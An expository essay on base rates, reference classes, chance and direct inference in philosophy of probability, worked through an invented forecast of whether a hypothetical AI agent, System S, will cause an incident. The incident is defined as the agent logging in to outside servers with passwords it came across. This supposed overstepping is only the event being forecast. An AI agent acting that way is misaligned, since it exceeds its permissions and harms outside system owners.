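# Base rates and single-case chances in forecasting the risk of a particular AI system

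## The question and the terms it needs

A base rate is the share of cases in a group that had a given outcome, such as the share of houses that burned last year or of companies that failed within five years of opening. Forecasters use base rates to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case, assuming it will go roughly as similar cases did. They can also estimate it from the make-up and circumstances of the new case itself. The two methods often give different probabilities. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over how a frequency in a group bears on one of its members, and some have denied that it bears on a single member at all. The problem is harder for forecasters of AI risk because their groups are small and each new system differs from its predecessors in ways that might matter a lot.

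In an invented example, a forecaster wants to know whether System S, a new AI agent, will cause an incident in its first year. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An incident here means an unauthorised action against an outside computer system, such as logging in to another company's server with a password the agent came across. The forecaster has first-year records for 40 earlier agents, also invented.

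| Class of earlier agents | Agents | Agents with an incident | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier agents | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Agents with open network access | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Agents from S's developer | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Agents from S's developer with open network access | 2 | 1 | 50% |

S has open network access and comes from that developer, so it belongs to all four classes. Because the rows overlap, we count each agent once: 15 of the 40 share at least one of the two features with S, and 5 of those 15 had an incident. The other 25 had one incident between them. The reference class problem is deciding which row's rate to use for S, and the arithmetic alone does not settle it.

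The developer also has evidence about S itself, including 600 test episodes without an incident. Suppose an analyst reviews this evidence and estimates a 2% probability of an incident. This is a single-case estimate, meaning a probability for one event based on evidence about that event rather than on a count of similar events. (The 2% is only illustrative, and how much 600 tests without an incident can support is a hard question.) Should the forecaster report 2%, 15%, 50%, or something in between?

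### Frequencies and the classes they come from

A relative frequency is one count divided by another. If an insurer paid fire claims on 30 of the 10,000 houses on its books last year, the relative frequency of fire claims among those houses was 0.3%. The set of cases counted, here the insured houses, is the reference class, and the relative frequency of an outcome in that class is the base rate. The observed frequency is the outcome's share among the cases someone examined, which can differ from its share in the whole class. If other agents with open network access ran last year and nobody kept records of them, the 33% in the table is an observed frequency, and the share among all such agents might be higher or lower.

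A frequency can be counted correctly and still be irrelevant to a single case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the philosopher Alan Hájek groups himself with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, so the frequency is one half, but it would be odd to conclude that his own probability of being under seven feet is one half. His more serious example is his probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of men, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with a certain number of vowels in their surnames, and the share who reach 80 presumably varies across most of these classes.

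Small classes also give coarse frequencies, because the frequency in a class of *n* cases can only be a multiple of 1/*n*. A coin tossed exactly once will show a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, however fair or bent it is. The bottom row of the table resembles S most closely but has the coarsest frequency. It contains only two agents, so the frequency had to be 0%, 50% or 100%, whatever those agents were like.

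Hájek uses the case of a coin tossed only once to argue against finite frequentism, the view that a probability is the actual frequency in a finite class. John Venn held this view in 1876, writing of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The view implies that a coin nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads. Hájek objects that such a coin can still have one, just as a coin nobody measures still has a diameter.

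### Chance

Before anyone tosses it, the coin seems to have a chance, which is an objective probability that belongs to a particular trial or set-up, whatever anyone believes about it. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis says that chance is neither a frequency nor a belief. He argues that a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year whether or not any similar atoms exist.

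Chance cannot be the same thing as frequency, because a frequency can differ from the underlying chance. Ten tosses of a fair coin yield exactly nine heads about once in a hundred tries, and the probability that a million tosses yield exactly half heads is roughly 1 in 1,250. Similarly, if each of the 40 earlier agents had an independent 10% chance of an incident, there would be six or more incidents about one time in five. A forecaster who saw six incidents and inferred a 15% chance would be wrong about every one of those agents.

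Lewis notes that people speak loosely when they call a coin fair, because the chance belongs to the whole set-up of coin, tosser, landing surface and surrounding air. If S has a chance of an incident, that chance likewise belongs to S together with its network permissions, its users and any monitoring around it. Putting the same software behind a stricter firewall may therefore change the chance without changing S.

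Chances also change over time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at eleven o'clock and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% on entry, fall to 26% after half an hour of bad turns and rise to 78% by a quarter to twelve. At 11:49 the walker reaches the centre, and from then on the chance is 100%. Lewis thinks that when people speak of "the" chance of something happening within a period, they usually mean the chance at the start of that period. For S, that is the day of release. The chance could be 15% on that day and much higher in month six, after a customer has given S a folder of passwords.

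It isn't obvious that S has such a chance at all. Lewis feels he has to argue that even the coin has one, and he appeals to the random making and breaking of chemical bonds between the metal and the air. Those who take chances to be real physical tendencies, or propensities, also disagree about what the tendency is toward. Karl Popper thought a fair die has a very strong tendency to produce a six in one-sixth of throws over an endless series. Ronald Giere thought it has a weak tendency, of strength one-sixth, to show a six on this throw. Richard von Mises, who tied probability to infinite sequences of trials, would have rejected the question about S. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know that person's health in detail.

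### Credence, and the step from a class to a case

A forecaster who sides with von Mises still has to decide whether to let S onto the network, and for that she needs at least a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people who agree about every count in the table can hold different credences about S.

The standard rule for revising a credence is conditionalization. When someone learns *E* and nothing stronger, their new credence in *H* should equal their old credence in *H* given *E*.

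$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E)$$

Someone who thinks a die is fair and learns only that it landed on an odd number should raise her credence in a one from 1/6 to 1/3. The rule determines how she should update her credences, but not which credences she should start with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a person can follow it, keep her credences consistent with the laws of probability, and still be nearly certain of something absurd.

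So something has to tie credences to the world, and the oldest candidate is direct inference, the step from a known frequency or chance to a probability for one case. The insurer takes it when it learns that 0.3% of houses burn and gives the house at the end of the lane a 0.3% probability of burning. Frank Ramsey described the same step with toadstools in the 1920s. For someone in the habit of judging yellow toadstools unwholesome, he said, the best degree of belief that a given yellow one is unwholesome will in general equal the proportion of yellow ones that are. As a formula, with *A* for the outcome:

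$$P(A \mid \text{relative frequency of } A = x) = x$$

The formula leaves out the class in which to take the frequency, and most of the trouble comes from that omission.

Lewis proposes a rule of almost the same shape with chance in place of frequency, and calls it the Principal Principle. Let *C* be a reasonable person's credences before any evidence comes in, let *X* be the proposition that the chance of *A* at a given time is *x*, and let *E* be the rest of the person's evidence. Then

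$$C(A \mid X \text{ and } E) = x$$

as long as *E* contains nothing that bears on the outcome except by way of its chance. He tests the rule on a case where chance and frequency pull apart. A coin has an off-centre weight. It has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, and thousands of tosses of duplicate coins gave about 90% heads. Yet someone remains certain that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. What should her credence in heads be? Still 50%, Lewis answers. The record matters only as evidence about the chance, and if it has somehow failed to shake her certainty about the chance, it has no other route to her credence about the toss. He concedes that she may be unreasonable to stay so certain. His claim is about what follows if she does.

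If a witness saw the coin land, credence should follow the witness's report rather than the chance, because the report is direct evidence of the outcome. For S, next year's incident log would be the same kind of evidence.

Nobody is certain of S's chance, of course. Lewis has an answer for uncertainty too, and it is the part of his account that a forecaster will use most. Suppose someone has credence 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, credence 22% that it is 35%, and credence 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how far she believes in each:

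$$(0.27 \times 0.50) + (0.22 \times 0.35) + (0.51 \times 0.80) = 0.62$$

She is certain that the chance is not 62%, because no coin she thinks possible has that chance. The number describes her state of information. A forecaster of S can be in the same position. If she has credence one half that S's chance of an incident is 2% and one half that it is 30%, her credence in an incident is 16%. This is close to the base rate among all 40 agents but means something quite different. One good piece of evidence about which sort of system S is could move her credence most of the way to 2% or to 30%. A colleague who was certain of a 16% chance would report the same figure but would not change it in response to the same evidence.

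### What "override" can mean

The claim that a base rate should override a single-case estimate can mean at least three things, which give different answers even with the same inputs. The example here uses the 2% estimate for S and, for now, a base rate of 15%.

The base rate might replace the estimate. The forecaster then discards the 2% and reports 15%, and further detail about the test episodes can change that only if it puts S in a different class. Disputes about direct inference are mostly about replacement. The dispute over reference classes is about which frequency should replace the estimate, and the philosopher Henry Kyburg's rules for a warranted chance statement specify when a frequency may do so. Kyburg and Isaac Levi also disagreed about whether a difference of unknown effect, such as a training method that none of the 40 earlier agents had, stops the base rate from applying.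 Lewis's weighted coin is an example of the reverse, in which a known chance replaces a frequency.

The base rate might instead only limit the estimate to a range. Six incidents in 40 agents are consistent with a fairly wide range of underlying rates; a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from about 7% to about 29%. A forecaster who treats that range as a limit would raise the analyst's 2% to 7%, the nearest point inside it. If the analyst had said 20%, the forecaster would leave the estimate alone, whereas under replacement she would cut it to 15%. This sense is especially relevant to Kyburg's evidential probability, which is itself an interval, set by what someone knows about frequencies. The open question there is what a person may do with a more precise number that falls inside or outside the interval.

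On the mildest reading, the forecaster takes a weighted average of the base rate and the estimate for the particular system. With equal weights she gets 8.5%. With three-quarters of the weight on the base rate she gets 11.75%, and whether to call that overriding the other estimate or just leaning toward the base rate is a matter of taste. The dispute is then about how to set the weights. One way is conditionalization, in which she starts with the base rate as her credence and treats the test results as evidence. The weights then follow from how strongly those results distinguish dangerous agents from safe ones. Statistical methods for combining a group's record with an individual's also weigh the two, as does most practical forecasting from tests and predecessors.

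In arguments about AI catastrophe, people can switch between senses of the word without anyone noticing. Someone who points out that no earlier technology has wiped out humanity may mean that a rate of zero should replace any estimate based on other arguments about AI, or only that the record should lower a high estimate. An objection that refutes the first claim may not refute the second.

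## The reference class problem

A forecaster who replaces an estimate with a base rate has to choose which base rate to use. The table for System S has four, from 15% to 50%, all correctly counted. In *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn wrote that any individual thing has endless attributes, so it belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things". Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). Both can be true, because most English people are not consumptive. John Smith is a consumptive Englishman. His probability of benefiting from Madeira is at most 10% if we class him with the English, but 90% if we class him with consumptives.

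Hans Reichenbach argued in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that to find the probability of a single event, we must place it in a reference class, and that because it fits into many classes, we get many probabilities. Like Venn, he took probabilities to be frequencies (in his case, the limit that a frequency approaches in an endless sequence). Both therefore had to explain what the probability of a single event could mean, as well as how to find it.

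### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, breaks this into two principles. The first is direct inference with the class written in, for a case *c* in a class *R* where an outcome *T* has frequency *u*:

$$c \in R \ \text{ and } \ \text{freq}(T \mid R) = u \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{PROB}(c \in T) = u$$

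The second principle is that this inference no longer holds if we also know that *c* belongs to a narrower class inside *R* where the frequency is different. If 40% of dogs live to twelve but 70% of dachshunds do, we should put the chance that Flint, a dachshund, will live to twelve at 70%.

Most defenders of this preference found it too obvious to argue for. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, argues for it from accuracy. He considers forecasters who know the exact frequency of an outcome in each of the most specific classes they can distinguish, and who give equal credence to cases they cannot tell apart. He scores them with proper scoring rules, which are measures of accuracy on which people expect to do best by reporting their actual credence. He proves that none of these forecasters can score better than the one whose credence for each case equals the frequency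 in its most specific class.

The finest classes of the 40 earlier agents are those that share both of S's features (1 incident in 2 agents), only its developer (1 in 3), only its network access (3 in 10), and neither (1 in 25). If we forecast a 15% risk for every agent and add up the squared differences between forecast and outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0, the total is 5.10. If we use the rate for each agent's class instead, the total falls to 4.23.

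But Thorn's proof compares forecasters on the same population whose frequencies they already know, and S isn't one of the 40. If we kept dividing until every agent had its own class, the squared error would be zero, but we would have learned nothing about S.

The rule also needs reliable statistics, but estimates become less reliable as the class narrows. The 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 7% to 29% for all 40 agents, 14% to 61% for the 12 with open network access, and 12% to 77% for the developer's five. For the two agents with both features, it is 9% to 91%, which rules out very little. The narrowest class contains only S, and its frequency is either 0% or 100%, but nobody knows which. Henry Kyburg drew attention to this difficulty, and his rules for selecting a class are partly a response to it.

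Suppose the forecaster decides that two agents are too few. The next larger classes are the 12 agents with network access and the developer's five agents, and neither class contains the other. Reichenbach advised forming no judgment in such cases. Thorn thinks that if we know only the two frequencies, we can reasonably conclude that the probability lies between them, in this case between 33% and 40%.

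We know a little more than that about S. The rate among all agents is 15%, so each feature is associated with a higher rate, and having both may be worse than having either one. If the two features occur independently among agents with incidents, and also among agents without them, the counts imply a rate of 65% for agents with both. The rate in the bottom row is 50%. Both figures lie outside Thorn's range, but the first assumes independence and the second is based on only two agents.

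Occasionally the counts for overlapping classes settle the matter. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) repeat the philosopher Renée Bolinger's version of a story about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, and the question is how probable it is that he paid. Bolinger uses the story to show that the evidence points several ways, but taken strictly, her numbers imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make 11 payers, but only 10 people paid, so at least one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. This reasoning can't be applied to S, because the table counts only earlier agents.

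### Hájek's argument that the problem is everyone's

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that a forecaster can't avoid the problem just by giving up the definition of probability as frequency. He separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version concerns what the probability of an event is, if it changes with how we classify the event. The epistemological version concerns which of these probabilities should guide someone's beliefs and decisions. Hájek then examines the other main accounts of probability in turn.

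On the classical account, which goes back to Laplace, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In Bas van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2 if we treat equal ranges of length as equally possible, 1/4 if we use the area of a face instead, and 1/8 if we use volume.

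John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap developed the logical account, which treats probability as the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. A hypothesis then has one probability for each body of evidence, so the evidence plays the role of the reference class. Carnap advised using all the evidence one has, which resembles Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class. In Carnap's systems, the probability also depends on the language used to describe the evidence.

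Popper attributes propensities to repeatable conditions. A single toss can be described as a toss of a coin, a toss of this coin, or a toss of this coin by this person onto this table. Each description specifies a different set of repeatable conditions, and the propensity to land heads might differ between them.

Subjectivists treat probabilities as credences. Those who require only that a person's credences be consistent with each other have no reference class problem, because they accept any consistent credence about John Smith. Others say that credences should follow known frequencies, and they face the problem because they have to say which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Fuller, likewise argues that reading predictions about individuals as credences rather than propensities does not solve the problem,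 because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain the credences.

So every account has a version that escapes the reference class problem. Hájek calls these versions "no-theory theories" and argues that they avoid the problem by leaving out what makes probability a useful guide to action. A subjectivist who accepts any consistent credence cannot explain why John Smith should care about the number his doctor gives him. Neither can a propensity theorist who says only that each event has its own propensity, without connecting propensities to anything we can observe or reason from.

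He does offer a solution to the metaphysical version. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones by a ratio:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

Hájek treats conditional probability, rather than unconditional probability, as basic. On this view, asking for the probability that John Smith lives to 61 is like asking how far away Leeds is without saying from where. Smith has one probability of living to 61 given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he is a consumptive Englishman of fifty, and neither has to be the single true probability. Similarly, S can have a 15% probability of an incident given that it is an AI agent and a 33% probability given that it is an AI agent with open network access. Hájek concedes that the epistemological version of the problem remains. The forecaster still has to choose which condition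 to use when deciding whether to let S onto the network.

Whether or not the analyst's 2% is better supported than the base rates, she has not avoided classification. Her main evidence is 600 test episodes of S without an incident, but these took place in a test environment, perhaps with easier tasks than customers will set. To get from them to a first-year probability, she has to judge how well clean tests predict a year without incidents. If she does that by recalling how earlier agents with clean tests went on to behave, she is using another reference class, which nobody has added to the table.

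Her estimate may still be better than the base rate, because analyzing a system's components can let her use reference classes with better statistics. Suppose S can reach an outside server only if a network filter fails, and engineers have records of thousands of such filters under similar loads. The analyst still has to put this filter in a class, but that class is large, and the failure rate may hardly change when she narrows it. She also needs the probability that S will try to get through, for which she may have very little data. Whether the 2% deserves more trust than the 15% depends on the worst-supported step in her reasoning. Hájek's argument means that she can't claim to avoid reference classes, but it doesn't favor the base-rate forecast either.

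### Three attempts to pick out the right class

Wesley Salmon wanted reference classes to be homogeneous, meaning that dividing the class does not change the frequency of the outcome. The atoms of one radioactive isotope seem to form such a class, because physicists know of no property that separates those that will decay this year from the rest. Since narrowing a homogeneous class does not change the frequency, Salmon recommended using the broadest one, which also has the most data.

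The 40 agents do not look homogeneous, because 4 of the 12 with network access had incidents and only 2 of the other 28 did. It is harder to tell whether the 12 are homogeneous. Dividing them by developer gives incident rates of 1 in 2 for S's developer and 3 in 10 for the others. But if the four incidents fell at random among the 12 agents, a given pair would include at least one of them 58% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. More data would help us judge this division, but it could not prove that the 12 are homogeneous. As Roth and Tolbert point out, homogeneity is a claim about every possible way of dividing the class, and nobody can confirm it with a finite amount of data and computation, so we cannot confirm that a class is the one Salmon describes.

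Other repairs deal with rigged classes. Thorn imagines 100 dachshunds, of which 70 live to twelve, and forms a class from Flint and all the dachshunds that die younger. This class includes Flint and is narrower than the class of dachshunds, but the frequency of living to twelve in it is either 0 or 1 in 31. Anyone can do the same with S. Grouping S with the eight networked agents that had no incident gives an incident frequency of at most 11%, while grouping it with the four that had one gives a frequency of at least 80%.

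Broad classes can be rigged too. Suppose birds outnumber sea tortoises ten to one. At least 90% of birds can fly, so at least 9 in 11 of the creatures that are birds or sea tortoises can fly. Herman is a sea tortoise, so he belongs to that class, and someone who knew nothing else about sea tortoises might conclude he can probably fly.

John Pollock excluded such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, Nelson Goodman's term for properties that let us generalise from observed cases to new ones. Thorn objects that Pollock gives no test for projectability, so in practice it means whatever is needed to block the bad examples. Thorn's own test starts from the assumption behind direct inference, that the case is as likely to have the outcome as a member drawn at random from the class. That assumption fails if we already know of a relevant difference between the case and the other members.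 In the rigged class, we know that every dachshund other than Flint dies before twelve, but we don't know whether Flint will. Thorn rules out a statistic if we can only work it out by treating the case separately in this way.

This test excludes rigged classes but not legitimate ones that conflict. Thorn says we can still suspend judgment in those cases, as Reichenbach proposed. The test also doesn't stop someone from searching the records for a convenient class. Someone could try 30 other descriptions before citing "networked agents released in spring", and that class would still pass, because the description is ordinary and anyone can count the incidents in it without treating S separately.

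Thorn, in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, also asks what to do when we know only roughly how frequent an outcome is in the narrower class. Suppose half of 1,000 cases have an outcome, and the case we care about belongs to a subclass of 100, of which at most half have it. Pollock's theory and its main rivals allow us to keep using 50%. Thorn thinks this is too high, because the subclass's frequency can't be above 50% and might well be below it. He averages the frequency over all the subclasses of 100 that fit what we know and gets about 46.5%.

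The method works badly when the knowledge comes from a sample. In Thorn's example, 80% of 10,000 cases have the outcome, and a sample from a subclass of 1,000 shows that the subclass's frequency is between 45% and 55%. Averaging gives 54.97%, because among subclasses of that size from an 80% population, nearly all those within the range are near the top of it. Thorn rejects this answer. The calculation treats the subclass as a random draw from the larger population, but the sample is strong evidence that it isn't. The agents from S's developer aren't a random draw from the 40 either. Hierarchical models can address how much the estimate for a small class should depend on data from a larger one, since they estimate the spread between classes as well as the average.

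The law professor Edward Cheng proposed a more practical repair in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009). He treats the choice of class as a problem of statistical model selection, which gives courts a consistent way to pick between the classes that the two sides put forward. One standard tool is Akaike's Information Criterion, or AIC:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of separate rates we estimate, and *L* is the probability of the actual records if those rates are right. A finer division fits the records at least as well, so *L* never falls, but each extra rate adds 2 to the score. We choose the division with the lowest score. If each of the 40 agents had its own class, the fit would be perfect and the score would be 80.

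| Division of the 40 agents | Rates | AIC | Rate for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 35.8 | 15% |
| By developer | 2 | 35.6 | 40% |
| By developer and network access | 4 | 35.2 | 50% |
| By network access | 2 | 33.7 | 33% |

AIC selects the division by network access, so S gets 33%. This is a definite answer, which Reichenbach's rule did not give, but a single different outcome could change it. If one networked agent from another developer had got through its year without an incident, division by developer would have had the lowest score, 31.2 against 31.9. The rate for S would then have risen from 33% to 40% because another company's product had one fewer incident.

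AIC also ranks only the divisions that someone thinks of. Separating agents with at least one of the two features from agents with neither scores 31.5 on the original records, which is better than all four rows, but a forecaster would probably think of this division only after looking at the counts. AIC estimates how well a division will predict new cases on average, provided they come from the same source as the old ones. A court that values houses every week can often assume that they do, but a forecaster of S would have to argue for it.

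### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert argue that the arbitrariness shrinks when a forecaster makes thousands of predictions, as insurers and hospitals do. They consider two statistical models that each give every person a probability, such as a patient's probability of being back in hospital within 12 weeks. Both models match the observed rates in every reference class that anyone has checked, yet they often disagree about individual patients. Machine learning researchers call this model multiplicity and have found it in practice.

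The solution is to use the disagreement to define a reference class. The patients for whom the models differ by more than some margin ε fall into two groups, those for whom the first model gives the higher probability and those for whom the second does. In the larger group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must miss the observed rate by more than ε/2. Suppose this group has 1,000 patients, and the first model gives them a 30% chance of returning on average while the second gives 10%. If 220 of them return, the first model was 8 points too high and the second 12 points too low. Correcting a model on such a group lowers its squared error by at least some minimum amount. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so repeated corrections must eventually leave few patients for whom the models differ by more than ε.

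The theorem, which Roth and Tolbert had proved with Scott Weinstein in 2023, guarantees with high probability that the two final models $f'_1$ and $f'_2$ are at least as accurate as the originals and satisfy

$$\Pr\big[\,|f'_1(e) - f'_2(e)| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where *e* is a person drawn from the population. For models that start out fairly accurate, Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 records would bring the two within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people, though the formula behind these figures leaves out constant factors. The number of records needed does not depend on how much detail each one contains.

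They say explicitly that this does not solve the problem of the single prediction. Data can only give us averages over fairly large groups, and nobody else matches a given patient in every respect. The guarantee covers a share of the population, so she may be among the 5% for whom the models' predictions still differ. Even if the predictions matched, that wouldn't show that they were her own probability, because two models that gave every patient the average readmission rate would also match perfectly.

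The theorem is much harder to apply to S than to the patient, because it needs tens of thousands of records drawn from the same population as the cases we want to predict, and there are only 40 earlier agents. If two models disagree only about S, the class of cases on which they disagree has one member, and we cannot observe a rate in it until the year is over.

### Denying that there is a problem

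Benedikt Höltgen argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". He thinks every probability comes from a prediction method, in which someone picks out features of a situation and feeds them into a model. The model may be as simple as a table of frequencies. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they had classed her with other women who carried a particular genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks it was right to call this her own risk, as long as we remember that it was constructed with a model and that another model could have given a different figure.

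He also thinks Hájek's conditional probabilities leave something out, because choosing a reference class doesn't determine the probability. Two insurers can both describe John Smith as a consumptive Englishman of fifty and still give him different probabilities because they use different mortality tables.

What makes a method good, for Höltgen, is calibration. If $p_i$ is the prediction for event *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the predictions are calibrated on a set of *d* events when

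$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i$$

An insurer that pays the same amount for every burned house needs to know how many will burn, and it can get that number from calibrated predictions without knowing which ones. Höltgen extends this to events that matter to different degrees. He proves that if someone's predictions are calibrated on each set of events with equal value to her, the total benefit she expects equals the total she gets. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so he advises choosing one we can expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about, and he thinks this leaves no further problem to solve.

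The advice does rule out some choices. Giving each of the 40 agents a 15% probability correctly predicts six incidents in total. But a company that runs only networked agents cares about those 12, and for them the flat rate predicts 1.8 incidents when there were four, so the company should choose another method. Two other methods do predict four. One gives all 12 agents 33%, and the other gives 50% to the two from S's developer and 30% to the other ten. The first gives S a probability of 33% and the second gives it 50%. Höltgen recognises that calibration can't be the only standard and that predictions should also separate cases as finely as possible. That favours the second method, although its figure for S comes from only two agents.

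If the only event of interest is whether S causes an incident, calibration doesn't help in advance. A single prediction can be calibrated only if it is close to 0 or 1. Höltgen accepts that his account has more difficulty when someone makes only a few predictions about very serious matters, as when choosing a cancer treatment, because we can't expect so few predictions to be calibrated. He replies that a good record still gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to trust a method on the next case. That is fair, but two methods with equally good records can give S different probabilities, and then we have the same reason to trust both.

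His argument therefore works against the metaphysical version of the problem, which Hájek had already given up, but has much less force against the epistemological one. Höltgen suggests judging policies rather than single decisions. This would suit a regulator who expects to license dozens of agents under one rule and can count the incidents afterwards, but it is less useful to a customer who must decide about S this week and may never make another decision like it.

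## Kyburg's rules for a warranted chance statement

A customer who must decide about S this week, and may never face a similar decision, still needs a probability. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, thought she could have an objective one. He agreed with Venn that a frequency belongs to a class and not to any one of its members. But he argued that what a person knows about frequencies, together with what she knows about the case, determines one correct probability for that case. He first called this epistemological probability, and later evidential probability. He published his first rules for finding it in 1961 and was still revising them forty years later.

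Kyburg and Teng (2001) say in *Evidential Probability* that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world, and that the probability of a specific event should depend on everything we know about that event. Doing both is hard because everything the forecaster knows about S, taken together, puts it in a class of one. She therefore has to set aside some of her knowledge, and Kyburg's rules are for deciding which part.

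### The definition

Kyburg defines probability relative to a body of knowledge *K*, the set of statements a person accepts. Relative to *K*, a statement *A* has the probability [*p*, *q*] when there are an individual *x* and classes *y* and *z* such that:

- *K* contains the statement that *A* is true if and only if *x* is a *z*;
- *K* contains the statement that *x* is a *y*;
- *K* contains the statement that the share of *y*s that are *z*s lies between *p* and *q*;
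- relative to *K*, *x* is a random member of *y* with respect to *z*.

In the running example, *A* is "System S causes an incident in its first year", *x* is S, *z* is the class of agents that cause an incident in their first year, and *y* might be the class of agents with open network access. The probability is an interval because people seldom know a frequency exactly.

The equivalence between *A* and "*x* is a *z*" lets a statistic about one thing bear on another. In *Objective Probability*, a paper from the 1980s that went online after his death, Kyburg (2013) makes it an axiom that two statements have the same probability if we know they are either both true or both false, even if they differ in meaning.

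Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a test gives the right answer for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. A patient who tests positive has the disease if and only if her result is right, so the test's 90% accuracy is a candidate for her probability of being ill. But 9 sick patients and 99 healthy ones test positive, so only 9 of the 108 positive results, or about 8%, are right. Kyburg's rules select the 8% because her result belongs to the class of positive results, which is narrower than the class of all results. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, and Kyburg says that his system preserves every use of the theorem that known frequencies justify.

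The statement about the share of *y*s that are *z*s covers the whole class, including members nobody has examined yet. People often, but not always, infer it from past frequencies, and Kyburg stresses that it is not a record of them.

In Kyburg's sense, S is a random member of the class of agents with open network access, with respect to incidents, if *K* gives us no reason to use the frequency in some other class instead. The name is misleading, because nobody needs to have picked S at random. Being a random member is a relation between S, the two classes and *K*, so it can change when someone learns something, even though nothing has happened to S. In Kyburg's coin example, we can treat the next toss as one of a class of tosses of which half land heads. Whether we can treat the fourteenth toss that way depends on whether anyone has made it yet and whether we know the result. If we saw it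 land heads, its probability of heads is 1 for us but still one half for a friend in the next room who saw nothing, and neither of us is mistaken.

Kyburg calls such probabilities objective in the way logic is. He holds that the probability a body of knowledge gives a statement doesn't depend on who has that knowledge, just as what follows from a set of premises doesn't depend on who accepts them. Two people with the same *K* who give S different probabilities can't both be right, though a subjectivist who requires only consistency would have to say they can.

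To test whether a case is a random member of a class when the frequencies are exact, Kyburg suggests a table of all the classes that contain the case, with the frequency in each. When two rows disagree, we delete the one for the broader class if it contains the other class, and otherwise we delete both. If we treated the four observed frequencies for S as exact, only the 50% row would remain, because the class of agents with both features lies inside the other three. If nobody had kept records for the two agents in that class, we would delete the rows for network access (33%) and for S's developer (40%), because they disagree and neither class contains the other. We would also delete the 15% row, because its class contains the other two. No row would be left, so S would have no probability.

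Kyburg attributes this simple version to Reichenbach, apart from the axiom about statements with the same truth value. He considers it limited because it can't use approximate knowledge of frequencies and often gives no probability at all. Stating probabilities as intervals solves both problems. Even someone who knows nothing about a class knows that the frequency in it lies between 0 and 1, so every statement gets at least the probability [0, 1].

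### From a sample to an interval

The forecaster has records of 12 agents with open network access, but she doesn't know the frequency of incidents among all such agents. To apply Kyburg's definition, she first has to use these records to infer an interval for that frequency. Kyburg treats this step as another direct inference.

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician who has written about Kyburg's system, uses the example of a bent coin that lands heads on 67 of 100 flips. Let θ be the unknown share of heads in the long run. Call a run of 100 flips representative if its share of heads is within 10 percentage points of θ. The standard deviation of the share of heads in 100 flips is

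$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{100}} \le 0.05$$

so 10 points is at least two standard deviations, and at least 95% of runs are representative whatever θ is. That is a fact of arithmetic about the class of runs, and it requires no opinion about the coin.

The observed run is a member of this class. If it is also a random member with respect to being representative, then the probability that it is representative is [.95, 1]. Because this run had 67% heads, it is representative if and only if θ lies between 57% and 77%. The statement that θ lies in that range therefore also has probability [.95, 1]. If the forecaster counts 95% as high enough to accept a statement, she adds this one to *K*. She can then conclude by direct inference that the probability of heads on the next flip is [.57, .77].

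Kyburg's method doesn't require a probability for each possible value of θ before the first flip, as a Bayesian's would, and he lists this among the advantages of his system. But if *K* contains frequencies for θ, the method uses them. Suppose the coin came from a box in which 99 of 100 coins are fair and one lands heads 67% of the time. A run of 67 heads is about 364 times as probable with the odd coin as with a fair one. Multiplying by the odds of 1 to 99 gives a probability of about 79% that this is the odd coin. The probability that θ lies between 57% and 77% is therefore also 79%, not 95% or more, so the forecaster can't accept the interval. She can no longer treat the run as a random member of the class of all runs, because she knows the frequencies in a more informative class, runs with coins from this box.

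The same applies to the 12 networked agents. If the forecaster knew that companies tend to keep records only after something has gone wrong, she couldn't treat the 12 as a random member of the class of samples of that size. Kyburg's condition requires only that *K* contain no evidence that the sample is atypical. This is much easier to meet than a requirement to prove that the sample is typical, and sometimes it is met only because nobody has looked for such evidence.

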